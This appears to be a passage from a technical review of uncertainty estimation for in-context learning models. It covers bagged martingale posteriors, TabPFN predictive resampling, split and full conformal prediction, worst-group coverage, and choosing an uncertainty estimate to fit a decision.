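The loss of reliability can be greater in harder problems. Wang and colleagues simulated regressions with 250 observations and 200 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero. The forecaster assumed constant noise. The table gives the results for those 50 coefficients.

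| Actual noise | Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Ordinary | 90.5% | 0.72 |
| Constant | Bagged | 91.4% | 2.77 |
| Varying | Ordinary | 78.5% | 0.72 |
| Varying | Bagged | 92.4% | 2.84 |

With constant noise, bagging made the intervals nearly four times as wide but raised coverage by less than one percentage point. It helped much more with varying noise. The exact Bayesian posterior under the same wrong assumption covered only 78.7%, so the low coverage came from the assumption, not from using imagined data. Bagging worked better for a forecaster that started from estimates favouring zero coefficients. Its coverage under varying noise rose from 70.2% to 94.7%, and its intervals became only about two and a half times as wide.

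Bagging widens the distribution but doesn't fully correct its centre. When Wang and colleagues estimated the 75th percentile of a skewed distribution, their estimates were too high on average, and intervals without bagging contained the true value only 33% to 45% of the time, even with up to 2,000 observations. Bagging raised coverage to between 81% and 93% but removed only part of the bias. Similarly, if a language model's imagined patients drifted towards recovery, bagging would widen the interval around an answer that was still too optimistic.

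The estimate also still needs long runs of imagined observations. Wang and colleagues used $n^{3/2}$ of them in these simulations, or 1,000 for 100 real ones. By that rule, a prompt with 32 examples would need about 180, but the language tests of the posterior hallucination rate used five.

### A martingale posterior without a proven martingale

TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network, is a transformer trained on simulated tables from many different priors. It predicts a missing entry from the completed rows in its context. Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026) used TabPFN for predictive resampling in *TabMGP*, even though its forecasts may not have the martingale property.

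Each run adds 500 imagined rows to the table, with inputs resampled from the earlier rows, then fits a linear or logistic regression to the whole table and records the coefficients. One hundred runs give a distribution for the coefficients, although TabPFN need not represent them internally.

One experiment added up Battiston and Cappello's step-by-step differences over 1,000 imagined rows. The total kept growing, so TabPFN didn't clearly meet even that weaker condition. But the differences were too close to the limits of numerical precision to show whether the apparent violation was real.

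Ng and colleagues then measured coverage directly, using 100 datasets for each of 30 problems. For real data, they treated the full dataset as the truth and gave TabPFN small random samples from it.

| Data | Number of problems | Coverage of 95% sets |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, numerical outcome | 7 | 99–100% |
| Real, numerical outcome | 9 | 90–100% |
| Simulated, yes-or-no outcome | 4 | 78–91% |
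| Real, yes-or-no outcome | 8 | 87–100% |
| Real, several categories | 2 | 93% and 97% |

With 100 datasets, these percentages have a standard error of about two points. Most results are therefore close to the target or above it, but the lower ones for yes-or-no outcomes show real undercoverage.

On the simulated yes-or-no problems, the Bayesian comparison method did even worse, with a coverage of 52% to 60%. This is weak evidence about Bayesian inference, because the researchers built the method's prior from the same data they used to update it, and counting the data twice roughly halves the variance. A conventional normal approximation that counted the data once had a coverage of 96% to 100%, so it was more reliable than TabPFN on these problems. On real data, TabPFN often had smaller sets with good coverage.

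To check whether the runs are long enough, Ng and colleagues plot the average distance between the coefficients before and after adding imagined rows. The distance should level off above zero, and it did so within 500 rows for most problems and within 1,000 for the rest. But passing this check doesn't show that the spread is correct. The forgetful coin forecaster would also pass, because each of its runs eventually settles.

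These results show that an exact martingale isn't necessary for useful coverage. But Ng and colleagues warn against assuming the same for language models. Unlike TabPFN, language models are sensitive to the order of their inputs, and they are trained on text rather than simulated statistical problems.

### Coverage without a Bayesian model

Conformal prediction avoids the question of whether the model is Bayesian. It uses past errors to turn forecasts into sets of answers, with a guaranteed coverage. The split version works like this for a classification task:

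1. Choose a fixed prompt, and set aside $n$ other labelled cases for calibration.
2. Have the model forecast each calibration case separately with that prompt. The score is 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and use the $k$-th smallest as the cutoff, where $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

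If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the resulting set $C(X)$ satisfies

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\geq 1-\alpha.$$

The proof uses exchangeability, which makes the correct label's score for the new case equally likely to have any rank among all $n+1$ scores. The chance that it is among the $k$ smallest is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

With 19 calibration reviews and a target of 90% coverage, $k=18$. If the 18th smallest score is 0.70, the set for a new review includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A forecast of 0.93 for "positive" and 0.07 for "negative" gives only "positive", while a forecast of 0.55 and 0.45 gives both. If there are no ties among the scores, the coverage is exactly 18/20, or 90%. With fewer than nine calibration reviews, $k$ is larger than $n$, so the set must include every label.

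The coverage guarantee requires the calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable, but it doesn't require the model to treat the examples in its prompt as exchangeable. The model can be sensitive to their order, have a poor prior, or fail every martingale test, and the guarantee still holds, though the prediction sets may be larger. A system can even choose examples by similarity, as long as it applies the same rule to calibration cases and new ones and draws the examples from a separate, fixed library.

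Drift breaks the guarantee. If forecast errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation grows by 50% after calibration, a 95% interval covers only 81% of new outcomes.

### Conformal prediction in context

Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, applied the split method to TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL. They had 1,536 labelled rows for each problem. They could put all the rows in the context and use the model's own 95% regions, or put 512 in the context and use the other 1,024 for calibration, with the 974th smallest score as the cutoff.

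On nine kinds of simulated data, the models' own regions covered 88% to 98% of outcomes on average. Calibration narrowed that range to between 94.7% and 95.4%. On real data about academic journals, calibration raised TabPFN's coverage from 91.5% to 94.8% and made its regions 26% longer. Using more rows for calibration generally made coverage more accurate but point predictions less accurate.

Users with few examples may prefer full conformal prediction, which uses every example for both prediction and calibration instead of setting some aside. It tries each possible answer for the new case, adds it to the data, and checks whether the resulting error is unusually large compared with the errors on the other examples. This normally means refitting a model for every candidate answer. *From predictions to confidence intervals* (Huang, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the refitting by placing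 each candidate answer in a transformer's context.

In simulated linear regressions, coverage of the 90% intervals approached the target as the context grew. Coverage stayed reliable when the inputs or coefficients had a different range from those in training, although the full distribution moved away from that of a standard conformal method. A wrong prior therefore changed the predictions but did not make their coverage unreliable.

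But the full method needs a model that treats the examples symmetrically, so Huang and colleagues used a simplified transformer with no causal mask. They suggest that extensions of conformal prediction to non-exchangeable data and asymmetric models could make the approach work for ordinary language models, but they did not test this.

### Average coverage is not coverage for every case

The conformal guarantee holds on average over new cases and possible calibration sets. With 19 calibration reviews and a target of 90%, there is an 8% chance of drawing a calibration set that gives less than 80% coverage on future reviews. A larger calibration set makes this much less likely.

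An overall coverage guarantee doesn't ensure equal coverage for different kinds of cases. De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *High Performance, Low Reliability*, describe a classifier whose one-label sets contain the correct label 60% of the time and whose five-label sets always do. If a quarter of the sets have one label and the rest have five, overall coverage is 90%, even though the one-label sets, which look the most confident, are the least reliable.

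One study compared eleven models on 112 datasets with a target coverage of 90%. For each dataset, it grouped the cases by the size of the conformal set and took the coverage of the worst group. That coverage averaged 49% to 52% for transformers such as TabPFN and 53% to 54% for gradient-boosted decision trees, an older method that combines many small trees. On 20 noisy simulated datasets, the gap was much larger, with 61% for the transformers and 84% for the trees. The transformers were better at distinguishing the classes in both comparisons.

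Part of the gap may come from the measure itself. The worst of several groups can look bad by chance if it contains few cases. De Melo Costa and colleagues' definition also doesn't exclude empty sets, which never contain the right label and are more common when a model is very accurate.

Park and colleagues found a similar limitation when they divided the journals into ten groups. Calibration reduced TabPFN's average coverage error across groups from 3.7 to 1.7 percentage points, but it increased the error in three groups, and in five for TabICL. A single cutoff can't correct both overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another. They also note that, without further assumptions, no useful method can use a finite sample to guarantee exact coverage for every possible input.

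Conformal prediction doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty either. A prediction set with both labels may mean that the review is ambiguous or that the prompt has too few examples to show what the labels mean. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites a result by Bengs and colleagues that minimizing a loss can't teach a model to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully, because nobody observes samples from the distribution over possible forecasts. This result applies to training on separate labels, but not to training on sequences of examples from a shared source, which is how prior-data fitted networks are trained.

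### Choosing an estimate for a decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends starting from the decision someone has to make. A useful first question is whether that decision depends on a future observation or on a parameter. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls uncertainty about a future observation predictive uncertainty and uncertainty about a parameter inference uncertainty.

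| Decision | Suitable estimate | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question or send it to a person | The forecast for this case | Calibration on recent labelled cases |
| Give a range for one new measurement | A conformal interval | Whether the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases |
| Give a range for a drug's success rate | A martingale posterior, perhaps bagged | Coverage on similar problems with known answers, and run length |
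| Choose which case to label next | An estimate of epistemic uncertainty | Whether it falls as examples accumulate |

Deciding whether to send a question to a person doesn't require separating the two kinds of uncertainty. If a review costs $2, a wrong answer costs $20, and the reviewer is always right, the review is worth paying for whenever the chance of an error is above 10%, whatever the cause. Average coverage of 90% isn't enough for this decision, which depends on the risk in the individual case.

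The split matters when choosing which cases to label. Mittal and colleagues give the example of patients whose disease outcome is hard to predict, either because it is inherently uncertain or because the model has seen too few similar patients. The forecasts may look the same, but labelling more cases helps only when the model has seen too few.

Even then, high epistemic uncertainty doesn't always make more data valuable. Suppose someone wins a bet by calling the next flip correctly, and the coin has landed heads seven times in ten. They should call heads, which wins with probability 2/3. One more practice flip would move the forecast probability of heads to 0.692 or 0.615. Heads would still be the better call either way, so the practice flip wouldn't help with this bet. Learning the exact bias would raise the average chance of winning only from 0.667 to 0.683. For the coin that has the same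 face on both sides, a single practice flip would raise the chance of winning to 1.
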